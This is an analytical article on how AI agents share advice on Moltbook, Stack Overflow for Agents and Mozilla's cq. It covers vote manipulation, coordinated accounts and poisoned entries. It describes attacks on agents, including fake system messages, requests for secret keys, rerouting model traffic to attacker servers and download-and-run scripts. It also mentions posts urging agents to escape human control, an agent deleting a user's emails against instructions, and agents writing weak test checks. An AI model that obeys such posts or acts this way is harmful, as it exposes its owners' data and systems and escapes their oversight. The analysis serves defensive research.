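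Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days and found that 97.3% of the comments had no upvotes. Upvotes can help readers notice a good comment on Stack Overflow, but a warning on Moltbook would rarely get any.

The researchers conclude that votes on the site don't measure quality, partly because upvotes barely correlated with post length. Length is a poor measure of quality, so that result proves little. Their findings on karma are more convincing. The account with the most karma, about 235,000 points, had published only four posts, and the top five accounts averaged ten posts. An agent that trusted high-karma authors would be relying on accounts with almost no record of giving advice.

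### The people behind the accounts

People can't post on Moltbook directly, but an owner can give an agent the exact words to post. Since early February, the site has required agents to solve a puzzle before posting. A person can solve the puzzle, or have a model solve it, and then post from a script.

The number of accounts also says little about the number of people. The security company Wiz found the site's database unprotected and learned from it that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, or 88 agents each. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, relays this finding and tries to work out which agents were acting by themselves. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, so Li calculated how irregular each account's timing was:

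irregularity = (standard deviation of the gaps between posts) ÷ (average gap)

The standard deviation measures how much the gaps vary. An agent that waits four hours before every post scores 0. If the gaps are one, one and ten hours, the average is still four hours, but the standard deviation is 4.2 hours and the score is about 1.1.

Li scored 9,838 accounts, each with at least five posts, on how irregularly they posted. He classed the 15.3% with scores below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with scores above 1 as influenced by people, and left the rest unclassified. But irregular timing has other causes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found it in 99 of the 100 most active accounts they examined, many of which typically acted again within a minute. They attribute this to scripts that work in bursts. A person may have started such a script, but the timing doesn't show whether that person also chose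 the words.

Li checked the method against a 44-hour outage, after which every agent had to log in again. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, which he takes as a sign that people were operating them. But he also explains a rise in regular accounts after the outage by saying that they returned before people did. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, so the 54.8% is a rough estimate at best.

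There is better evidence that some people ran many accounts. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) examined about 27,000 accounts from the site's first nine days and found signs of coordination in 13.7% of them, such as numbered names, identical posts or activity at the same times. Accounts with 136 different names posted one cryptocurrency message 2,411 times.

Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that there were no bot farms on Moltbook. They looked at 106,916 accounts on the social network X that owners had linked to their agents, and 99.99% of these had only one agent. But 71% of the X accounts had neither a profile picture nor a description, and Zenity Labs notes that opening extra accounts is easy. One person could therefore have hundreds of X accounts with one agent each.

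It can also be hard to tell how many people are behind a campaign. In Li's data, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a single operator. But their comments varied more than those of other accounts, so there may have been several operators, or one who used many templates.

When an agent looks for advice, five accounts recommending the same fix may therefore all belong to one person. Voting rings cause the same problem on Stack Overflow, but there the members have to build up several accounts that look human.

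### Moltbook since Meta bought it

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 for an undisclosed price and hired Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, according to Fortune (2026). DW reports that they joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division. By then the site claimed 2.8 million agents, but owners had verified just under 200,000 of them through X, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta just snapped up Moltbook, the ‘Reddit for AI’*. A few days after the sale, a user on X reported that Meta had cancelled every agent's access key and that owners had to go through a new verification.

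Agents seem to have kept posting for months. The October 2026 revision of Garcia's paper covers about three times as many posts as Zerhoudi and colleagues had collected by 9 March. At the early March rate of about 17,600 posts a day, agents would have needed roughly five months to write the additional posts.

The studies of harmful posts used data from January to early March, before Meta bought the site, so they can't show whether Meta has made it safer.

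### How many posts were malicious

*When Agents Talk*, the report by 10a Labs, covers 228,684 posts that more than 39,500 accounts published between 28 January and 13 February. The researchers had a language model separate harmful posts from benign ones and sort the harmful posts into three categories. If a post fitted several categories, they used the most serious one.

| Category | Posts | Share |
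|---|---|---|
| Benign | 186,891 | 81.72% |
| Toxic, such as insults and hate speech | 8,453 | 3.70% |
| Manipulative, such as scare tactics and demands for obedience | 29,449 | 12.88% |
| Malicious, such as scams and theft of passwords | 3,378 | 1.48% |
| Harmful, with no category assigned | 513 | 0.22% |

Harmful posts made up 18.28% of the total, which 10a Labs presents as evidence that agents encounter dangerous instructions in ordinary discussions. The figure is a misleading measure of dangerous advice because the model labeled about 70% of the harmful posts as manipulative. Human reviewers disagreed with the model most often about this category, and 10a Labs acknowledges that it may be too broad.

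One person may also have written roughly a sixth of the harmful posts. On 31 January, two accounts that probably had the same operator published 7,179 hostile, manipulative or deceptive messages, 4,999 of them within one minute.

The 1.48% figure for malicious posts is a better guide to malicious advice. An agent that reads 15 new posts every 30 minutes reads 720 a day, and about 11 of them would be malicious if malicious posts were spread evenly. The real number would vary widely because spam arrives in bursts.

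This percentage depends on the classifier's accuracy, and 10a Labs doesn't publish an error rate. Reviewers checked about 400 posts from all the categories and improved the classifier's instructions where they disagreed with its labels. A cybersecurity expert also reviewed the posts it flagged as malicious, which should have removed many false alarms. But a sample of 400 is too small to show how many malicious posts the classifier missed among the nearly 187,000 it labeled benign.

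Zerhoudi and colleagues used a different method. They started with 44,376 posts that two experts had labelled, then gave each new post or comment the label of the examples it most resembled. They classed 7.2% as malicious, almost five times the share in *When Agents Talk*. Their data included comments and covered a longer period, which may explain part of the gap. Their method may also mistake a warning about a scam for the scam itself, since the two can be worded much the same way.

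Neither study looked for insecure or outdated advice that agents gave in good faith. If an agent recommended `verify=False` to be helpful, 10a Labs would probably have classified the post as benign. The amount of such advice on Moltbook is therefore unknown, although Willison found plenty of useful technical information there.

### Advice to run commands, reroute traffic and install skills

Most of the malicious posts had little to do with configuring a computer. The largest groups were trading scams, false predictions of the collapse of civilisation and links to cryptocurrency scams. 10a Labs also describes several kinds of technical advice, but doesn't report a total for each.

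Some posts included commands for agents to run. One offered a quick way to join a service, with a command that downloaded a script from the author's server and ran it immediately. As with a malicious package, the agent has no chance to inspect the code before it runs.

Other posts told agents to reroute their model traffic. An agent normally sends its prompts to the company that runs its model, such as Anthropic. One post offered free access to a Claude model for agents that sent their prompts to a different server. Whoever runs that server can read the prompts, including any code or passwords in them, and can alter the replies. The attacker in the invoice example had to get between the program and the supplier, but here the agent deliberately connects to the attacker's server, so a certificate check would pass. A functional check would also pass as long as the server returned sensible answers.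 The attacker could then wait for an important task and alter the replies that direct the agent's actions.

A third kind of advice was to install a stranger's skill, which the agent might then use in later sessions. Almost half of the 971,325 links that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected from Moltbook led to ClawHub, a reasonable place to look for OpenClaw skills. Most of the links on Moltbook were in comments, in a pattern that the researchers attribute to automated spam.

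Some malicious posts used prompt injection instead of advice, such as a fake system message ordering agents to upvote something. Others were direct requests for agents' secret keys.

*When Agents Talk* sorts malicious posts into groups. In one, seven accounts published 16 posts that told agents to download and run a script. In another, three accounts published 50 posts that spread software for controlling a computer remotely. These numbers are probably too low, because the program that grouped the posts left 752 malicious ones unsorted.

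According to 10a Labs, harmful posts appeared in ordinary discussions about trading, automation and agents' tools, not on separate boards that an owner could block. Zerhoudi and colleagues similarly classed 48% of posts and comments about economic subjects as malicious, compared with 10.5% of those about technology and 0.5% of those about socialising. Blocking boards by subject wouldn't help much, because 92.5% of the boards with enough posts to analyse mixed nearly every subject.

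Only 19.9% of malicious comments appeared under malicious posts, so an agent that screened posts but not replies would miss most of these comments.

10a Labs did not measure whether any agent followed the advice. Its researchers saw the posts but not the computers of the agents that read them.

### Action words and warnings

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, studied how agents respond when a post tells them to do something. They examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from 14,490 agents. To find instructions, they made a list of words and phrases such as "use", "run", "should", "must" and "how to", and gave each post a score:

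score = (number of action words) ÷ (total number of words)

The study counted the 7,173 posts (18.4%) that scored above 0 as action-inducing. The similarity to 10a Labs' 18.28% is a coincidence, because this study counted posts that contained certain words, while 10a Labs counted posts that a model classified as harmful.

The score doesn't measure danger. Suppose two agents answer the question about the failing invoice download:

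| Answer | Action words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "You should use the supplier's own certificate" | should, use | 2 ÷ 7 = 0.29 |
| "Setting verify to False makes the error disappear" | None from the paper's examples | 0 |

Under Manik and Wang's method, the safe answer counts as action-inducing but the insecure one doesn't. They acknowledge that the method is based only on wording, not on whether an instruction is correct or meant to do harm.

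Manik and Wang also sorted the comments by keyword. Phrases such as "good idea" and "this works" counted as endorsements, while "unsafe", "risky" and "don't do this" counted as warnings. Most comments contained neither. Warnings made up a larger share of the comments on action-inducing posts than on other posts, and endorsements made up a slightly smaller share. They conclude that agents regulate each other to some extent without human supervision.

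This conclusion is uncertain for several reasons. Endorsements still outnumbered warnings across all the comments. The keyword method can't distinguish "this is risky" from "this isn't risky at all". Posts with instructions may also be more technical, and technical discussions may use words like "unsafe" more often even when nobody objects to the post. Manik and Wang call the difference significant but don't report a statistical test. The data contained only about one comment for every seven posts. They also assumed that every comment came from an autonomous agent, though people could have written some of the warnings.

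### Do agents correct each other?

Zhang and colleagues classified replies to posts that their program had flagged as attacks. They counted 7.5% of the replies as defensive, for example because they warned or reported someone, and 4.9% as compliant. Another 17% discussed the post as a philosophical question, which may be because some of the most popular flagged posts urged agents to free themselves from human control. "Compliant" describes what a reply said, so it doesn't show that an agent carried out an instruction.

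These results partly support Manik and Wang, since warnings were more common than compliance. But only about one reply in 13 was defensive, so an agent that read two or three replies would usually see no warning.

The larger study by Zerhoudi and colleagues found even less correction. It used a model trained on human debates to compare comments with the posts they answered, and detected disagreement in 0.01% of cases and no logical connection in 65%. The model may have missed warnings that didn't look like arguments in a debate, so the true rate of disagreement is probably higher. But downvotes, which don't depend on the model, were also rare, with only 1,084 across 6.7 million comments. The ten accounts that posted the most harmful material had 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

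The studies are easier to reconcile if some agents write warnings but hardly any downvote bad advice. An agent that ranks posts by score would then miss the warnings, while one that reads the comments might find them. The warnings would seldom lead to a correction, because 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads. A tool like Dicos, which relies on authors fixing their code after someone objects, would have few such fixes to use.

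Zhang and colleagues also report that attack posts scored six times as high as other posts, with an average of 309 compared with 51. But four posts with scores between 586,000 and 731,000 account for more than half of the attack posts' total, so the average does not reflect a typical attack post. The highest score is about 27 times the number of agents in the data. Another post at the time described a flaw in the voting system and included code that exploited it, so the scores may well be false. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' later data, no post had more than 7,858 upvotes. In *When Agents Talk*, every group of malicious posts averaged fewer than five upvotes.

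Agents do discuss security in general. Among the 4,943 heavily discussed posts that 10a Labs sorted by subject, security incidents and untrustworthy code were the third most common topic, with 113 posts. These discussions can help agents that happen to read them, but they don't add a warning to the bad advice.

Moltbook could ask agents to correct wrong posts more often. It had long encouraged them in its files to upvote helpful posts and correct wrong ones, but Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents mostly ignored such suggestions until they became steps in the check-in instructions. When Moltbook added an explicit step for upvoting in March, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8% over the next few days.

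An explicit step for warning about unsafe advice might work better, but nobody has tested one. It could also produce many careless warnings. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 51% of comments were exact copies of other comments, and agents that repeat the same philosophical remark across posts could repeat "this looks unsafe" in the same way.

### Zenity's field test

Zenity Labs, the research group of a security company, tested whether posts on Moltbook could get agents to act outside the site. Its researchers posted links to a harmless page that recorded its visitors. In less than a week, the page had more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries, including 468 addresses in the United States. Other agents began to post their own variants of the researchers' posts.

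The number of agents is less certain. Zenity Labs counted each internet address as one agent, but an agent's address can change, and several agents can share one. The article reports over 1,000 agents in its results but "hundreds" in its conclusion. It also doesn't explain how the researchers excluded people and automatic link scanners. Spam probably pushed the posts out of the feed before many agents saw them. Without knowing how many agents read the posts, nobody can calculate what share opened the link.

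Opening a link is also a much smaller step than changing a system. Many owners let their agents read web pages freely but would want to approve a command or a new skill. The models may also be more careful with riskier requests. The researchers' own agents, which ran on GPT-5.2 and Claude models, largely ignored simple prompt injections when tested with different posts. The field test therefore doesn't show that 1,000 agents would have run a malicious command, although Zenity Labs warns that attackers could use the same approach to cause serious harm.

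The link could still be the start of an attack, because the page's owner can change its text at any time. A filter that found the Moltbook post harmless would not have checked what the page said an hour later.

The reposted variants may do more to spread bad advice than the visits do. They would remain if someone deleted the original post, and a later reader may mistake them for independent recommendations. But Zenity Labs links to only three examples and can't tell whether those agents had adopted the idea, were imitating a post they had just read, or were following their owners' orders.

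Researchers would need records from an agent's computer to find out whether a post changes what the agent does. They could compare its skills, saved notes and settings before and after it read the post, and check whether it used the advice in a later task. None of the Moltbook studies had access to these records.

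## Stack Overflow for Agents and Mozilla's cq

Stack Overflow for Agents and Mozilla.ai's cq, both launched in 2026, ask agents to try a fix and report what happened, whereas an upvote on Moltbook doesn't show whether the agent tried the advice. Both systems treat a fix as more reliable as more agents confirm it. But the reports mainly record whether the fix worked, so an insecure fix such as `verify=False` could collect many honest confirmations.

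### Repeated mistakes and fewer questions

Both companies want agents to learn from each other. In Stack Overflow's example, an agent in San Francisco spends 20 minutes on a problem that an agent in London solved five minutes earlier. The London agent's solution disappears when its session ends, so other agents can't use it.

Peter Wilson, the Mozilla.ai engineer who proposed cq, described a real case in *Show HN* on the forum Hacker News, where he posted as peteski22. Claude Code kept writing build files that used old versions of GitHub's components because it had learned those versions in training. He pointed out the mistake, and the agent saved a note in cq. Later, an agent using an OpenAI model found the note while working on a different project, looked up the current versions and used them.

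People also post far fewer questions for agents to learn from. Mozilla.ai's announcement, *cq* (2026), reports that Stack Overflow received more than 200,000 questions a month at its peak in 2014 and 3,862 in December 2025, a fall of about 98%. *The Ghost Town Graph* (Hermes, 2026) puts the number below 1,000 a month by October 2026. The blog's author account is called "hermes-bot", so a program may have written the post, but the post cites a public database query that anyone can rerun.

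Although Mozilla.ai dates the drop to around the launch of ChatGPT, it began around 2014, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead*, so AI can't be the only cause. Stack Overflow's head of community rejects predictions of the company's demise, arguing in a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) that people still use the knowledge but reach it in other ways. That is true of the old answers, but an archive with few new questions is little help with software that has changed recently.

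### How an agent posts on Stack Overflow for Agents

Stack Overflow opened the site as a beta on 10 June 2026. An owner gives their agent a file of instructions, and the agent then exchanges data with the site directly instead of reading web pages.

The agent is supposed to search the site before it starts a task or when it gets stuck. If it finds nothing useful and solves the problem itself, it drafts a post. Agents that later try the advice report how it went, and their reports appear with the post, along with votes and replies. Stack Overflow wants readers to see everything others have tried, so askers don't pick a single accepted answer.

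There are three types of post. A Question describes an unsolved problem and what the agent has already tried. A TIL ("today I learned") describes a problem the agent has solved, its cause and the attempts that failed. A Blueprint describes a reusable design for a kind of system, its drawbacks and when it fails. Stack Overflow sets the highest standard for Blueprints because a bad one can mislead every agent that builds that kind of system. The invoice workaround would probably appear as a TIL, but a Blueprint for connecting to suppliers could put the same line in many programs. Agents use TILs and Blueprints more than questions and answers, according to PHP Architect's *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato*.

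The site's instructions tell the agent to show each draft to its owner before publishing it. InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* reports that publication requires the owner's approval. Stack Overflow's announcement says that people approve what gets published, but the only mechanism it describes is the instruction to the agent. The instruction may not be enough, because agents don't always obey such instructions, as Summer Yue found when OpenClaw deleted her emails. Alex Lato, Stack Overflow's vice-president of product, says in Techstrong TV's *Verified Knowledge for AI Coding Agents* that moderation also runs before anything becomes public.

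An owner may also approve a draft without understanding it. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers tended to trust agents more when working with unfamiliar technology. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and thought the code looked fine, but admitted he didn't know Go well enough to judge. An owner who left the certificate error to an agent because they didn't understand certificates would struggle to review a post about it.

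Every agent is linked to a person's Stack Overflow account, and what it posts, votes for or verifies affects that person's reputation. This gives owners a reason to be careful and helps the site trace a bad post, but the link doesn't show how much the owner knows. The announcement's sample agent, JonnyFive, belongs to Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, whose account had 101 points.

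### Votes, verification reports and trust

An agent can vote for a post because it looks right, but it is supposed to file a verification report only after using the advice. *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents* (goncalovelosa, 2026) lists the three possible results: the advice worked as written, worked with changes, or did not work. The agent can also describe what it changed and the conditions in which the advice worked. These reports count for more than votes, and agents earn reputation by filing them, not by writing posts.

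Stack Overflow's launch announcement doesn't explain how the site's trust system combines votes and reports, so outsiders can't calculate from it how many reports of success would cancel out one report of failure.

Moltbook provides more evidence that votes alone are a poor signal. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) used an AI model to rate three comments by each of the site's 5,000 most active commenters. The agents' average ratings had almost no correlation with their upvotes (0.03, where 0 means none and 1 means a perfect match). However, the model judged only the comments' text and didn't test whether the advice worked.

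Reports are better evidence than votes if the agents test the advice properly. As goncalovelosa points out, an agent can believe it has succeeded when it hasn't. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) examined 86,156 changes that agents made to test files in 2,807 projects and found that 80.2% contained weak checks of the result or no explicit check. Such a test of the invoice program might pass because the program ran to the end, even if it downloaded nothing.

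*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) sorts ways of checking an agent's work into eight levels, from formal proof at the top to the model's own judgement at the bottom. Tests that run the code are in the second level, and agreement between agents is in the seventh. Thirty reports on a post could belong to either level, depending on whether the agents ran a test or only thought the fix had worked.

Agents also probably won't check a post just because it has a low score. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested whether signs of trustworthiness changed how coding assistants installed research software. The assistants almost never checked anything, with or without such signs. They made some kind of check in 8 of 1,344 trials with the signs and in none of 384 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Installing software differs from reading a post,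 so this evidence is indirect.

### How cq shares entries

Each entry in cq, called a knowledge unit, has a short summary, a longer explanation, a recommended action, and a record of who proposed and approved it. *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (Wilson, 2026) gives an example entry about Stripe, a payments company. When a program sends too many requests, Stripe's server replies with a success code but puts an error message in the body. The entry tells agents to look for that message before assuming that the request succeeded.

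Entries can spread through three levels:

| Level | Who can use the entry | What happens before it gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Local | One user's agents | Automatic checks for personal data, prompt injection and poor quality |
| Team | Agents in the same organisation | Someone in the organisation approves it |
| Public | Any agent | The contributor removes company details, and reviewers approve it |

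Individuals can nominate an entry directly for the public level, but companies have to pass it through the team level first. The original stays where it was, so a team keeps a useful entry even if the public reviewers reject it.

Mozilla.ai describes cq's approach as trust "through use, not authority". According to *Architecture*, cq's design document, a new entry starts with a confidence of 0.5, which rises as other agents confirm the entry and can start to fall after 90 days without a new confirmation. This should help with outdated advice, because agents will stop confirming a fix once it stops working. An agent can also flag an entry as incorrect or out of date.

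Much of the public level is still a plan. In *cq exchange*, Mozilla.ai announced a hosted version with a public collection that any agent can search. At launch, only Mozilla.ai could add entries, and it was still building a way for other people to nominate theirs. Strangers therefore couldn't plant entries directly, but the collection also couldn't grow from other people's experience.

### How cq handles poisoned entries

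Wilson's proposal has several defences against poisoned entries, which someone adds to mislead other agents. Automatic checks scan for prompt injection and for bias towards a company's products. The system also flags anyone who contributes an unusual amount, requires confirmations from varied sources, and has people review an entry before it spreads further.

Some similar systems ask contributors to deposit money, which they lose if their information turns out to be bad. Wilson warns that this could let a rich company "pay to pollute", accepting the losses to spread advice such as "Always use our API". He would give deposits less weight than independent confirmations and human review. He also suggests making it expensive to introduce a new claim but cheap to confirm an existing one. That would slow down anyone trying to flood the system with bad entries, but it would also make it easy for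 a popular insecure fix to collect confirmations.

Wilson acknowledges that a human reviewer can judge whether an entry looks correct, widely useful and safe, but can't recreate the conditions in which the agent found it. He calls this kind of review a practical choice and compares it with how people review contributions to Stack Overflow and Wikipedia. His defence is reasonable for the Stripe example, which depends on how a server behaved on a particular day. Reviewers may do better with `verify=False`, because anyone who understands certificates can recognise the danger without running the program.

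The design also automatically checks entries for "security implications" when they move up a level. Wilson's example is an entry that would expose details of a company's systems. A check for that kind of leak wouldn't necessarily detect advice that makes the reader's system insecure.

### The certificate fix in both systems

Suppose an agent fixes the invoice program with `verify=False` and writes up the solution. Other agents with the same error copy it, and their downloads start working too.

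| Stage | Stack Overflow for Agents | cq |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes up the fix | Its owner should see the draft | The entry goes into the local store with a confidence of 0.5 |
| Before other people's agents see it | The owner approves it and moderation runs | A team reviewer approves it |
| Other agents use it | They report that it worked as written | They confirm it, and confidence rises |
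| An agent notices the flaw | It can downvote, reply or explain in its report | It can flag the entry as incorrect |

In both systems, the best chance to catch the fault is before the fix reaches anyone else. An owner or reviewer who understands certificates could reject the fix, or change it to recommend trusting the supplier's certificate authority. The automatic checks would probably let the fix through, since it contains no personal data and no command to the agent.

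Once the fix is available, every honest success makes it look better. A commenter replying to peteski22 made this objection to cq, arguing that its score confuses "an agent used this and didn't obviously break" with being correct. The likelihood ratio used earlier for accepted answers shows why. If both the insecure fix and the safe one remove the error 95% of the time, then

likelihood ratio = 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1

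A successful report therefore provides no information about security. A hundred of them provide none either, although they make the fix look well tested.

An agent that notices the flaw also has no good choice among Stack Overflow's three results. Reporting that the fix did not work would be false. If the agent trusts the supplier's authority instead, it could truthfully report that the post worked with changes, but that might still count in the post's favour. The agent could explain the danger in its report or in a reply, but another agent that looked only at the score would miss the explanation. A downvote would count for less than the successful reports.

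In cq, an agent can reuse its own mistake before any person has seen the entry, because the local level needs no approval. The 90-day rule removes trust from fixes that agents no longer confirm, but `verify=False` will keep removing certificate errors for years, so agents can keep confirming it. A safe entry about a rarely used service could lose trust while the insecure one keeps it.

Preparing an entry for the public could make it more dangerous. Contributors have to remove details about their own company, so an entry that said "on our test server" might become general advice about certificate errors. A reviewer would need to check that the entry still limits the advice to test servers.

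Correcting the entry later would not change programs that already contained the line. Wilson proposes notifying an organisation when a public entry it contributed to becomes outdated or disputed. That is more than the original Stack Overflow does for people who copy code, but the notice would go to contributors, not to all the organisations that followed the advice.

### Adding a security check to the reports

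If each report also had to include the result of a security check, the agent could run CodeQL's scan or the staged attack described earlier on the invoice program. Both detect `verify=False`, so the agent would report that the fix worked but was unsafe.

The site would then have to decide how much this report counts. If it averaged all the results, one security failure among 100 successes would hardly change the score. It would be safer to put a warning on the post, or hide it, until someone had investigated the failure. A false alarm could hide a good post for a while, but agents could still use the official documentation.

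A passed check would also be worth more than a successful download. In the sample that Chen and colleagues studied, 45% of answers were insecure, which is odds of 0.82. Suppose a check wrongly passes 10% of insecure fixes and correctly passes 95% of secure ones. For a fix that passes,

odds that it is insecure = 0.82 × (0.10 ÷ 0.95) = 0.086

That is a probability of about 8%. If the code also passed a different check by another agent, with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes, the probability would fall to about 1%. But if every agent ran the same version of the same scanner on the same code, they would all miss the same flaws, and the probability would still be 8% after 50 reports.

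Agents would also need to run a real test, which the site could supply because agents often write tests with weak checks. Another commenter on Hacker News suggested testing each claim in a container with made-up data and publishing the test settings with the result. Others replied that a partial solution would still be unsafe, and that attackers could submit claims faster than anyone could afford to test them. Because of the cost, it makes sense to test an entry only when someone wants to promote or use it. A test that misses some flaws is still worth running, because the agent would otherwise take untested advice from the same place.

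A security check wouldn't catch the planted certificate file, which passes both of these checks and the functional one. Honest reports would then make the malicious post look safer.

### One operator with many verifiers

Lato told Techstrong TV that she already had a dozen agents on the site. If a dozen agents with the same model and settings tried a fix in one company's systems, they would file 12 reports of a single experience. Stack Overflow knows who owns each agent, so it could count those reports as one, but it didn't mention such a rule in its announcement.

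In cq, confirmations by three agents from three organisations count for more than confirmations by 800 agents from two. Agents reading an entry can also see which model families confirmed it. These measures prevent one large company from dominating the score. They don't prevent advice to use `verify=False` from scoring well, because agents at hundreds of unrelated companies could try it and truthfully report success.

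A dishonest operator could open many accounts, as people have done on Moltbook and the original Stack Overflow. Because the site rewards verification, the operator's agents could easily build a reputation by confirming fixes that work, then vouch for the planted certificate file. A commenter on the cq launch made a similar point about networks of bots that submit trivial but correct entries. On a site for people, building an old and respected account takes years, which is a long time to spend preparing one attack.

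Counting organisations is a defence only if fake ones are hard to create. Wilson is considering several ways to identify contributors, from ordinary logins to digital credentials that link an agent to the company running it. The hosted version of cq accepts GitHub and Google accounts, which are free to open. Mozilla.ai's policy of letting no one else add public entries is therefore a stronger defence, for as long as it stays in place.

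One Hacker News commenter proposed replacing the single score shared by everyone with personal scores. Each agent would start with the people its owner trusts and give some trust to the people they endorse. A thousand fake accounts that endorsed each other would gain nothing unless someone the agent already trusted endorsed one of them. Another commenter objected that attackers could earn such an endorsement by being helpful at first. Personal scores would still make an attack harder, but they can't correct an honest mistake shared by everyone the agent trusts.

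People may not question this kind of agreement either. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, a developer described giving the same request to two agents and feeling more confident when their answers were similar. If both agents had read the same post, the second answer would add little evidence that the first was correct.

### Early use and criticism

The available figures show growing interest but don't measure how much agents rely on either system. EconoTimes' *Stack Overflow for Agents Saw Creation Rise Up to 10 Times* (2026) reports that after a ChatGPT plugin became available, owners registered new agents at up to ten times the earlier rate. The new rate could still be low if few owners registered agents before. More than 1,100 people had starred cq on GitHub, which is similar to bookmarking it, by the time Mozilla.ai launched the hosted version.

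No outside evaluation appears to have measured what share of the posts or entries are insecure. The press coverage doesn't mention any incident caused by advice from either system, though a company that followed an insecure fix might not know where the fix came from.

Many Stack Overflow users disliked the idea. According to goncalovelosa, the announcement had a score of −48 on the site's discussion forum, and all 12 answers were critical. In the most popular answer, a user asked how the company would make money from agents, which don't look at advertisements. In another, a user pointed out that Stack Overflow's terms of service banned AI agents from using the platform.

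Users also objected that the posts don't have the original site's Creative Commons licence. A more restrictive licence could make it harder for researchers to collect the agents' posts and look for insecure code, as they did with posts on the original site.

Lato contrasts Stack Overflow's approach with Moltbook's, which she describes as "release and see what happens". She says the company started with individual developers and wants to learn what works before offering the service to organisations. When Wilson introduced cq, he acknowledged that difficult privacy and governance problems remained and said the team was focusing first on making cq useful in people's daily work.

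The hostility could make the new site worse at catching insecure advice. goncalovelosa worries that people will stop contributing if they think agents are profiting from their unpaid work. Some of those people understand certificates, and they are the most likely to object to an insecure fix that many users have reported as working.
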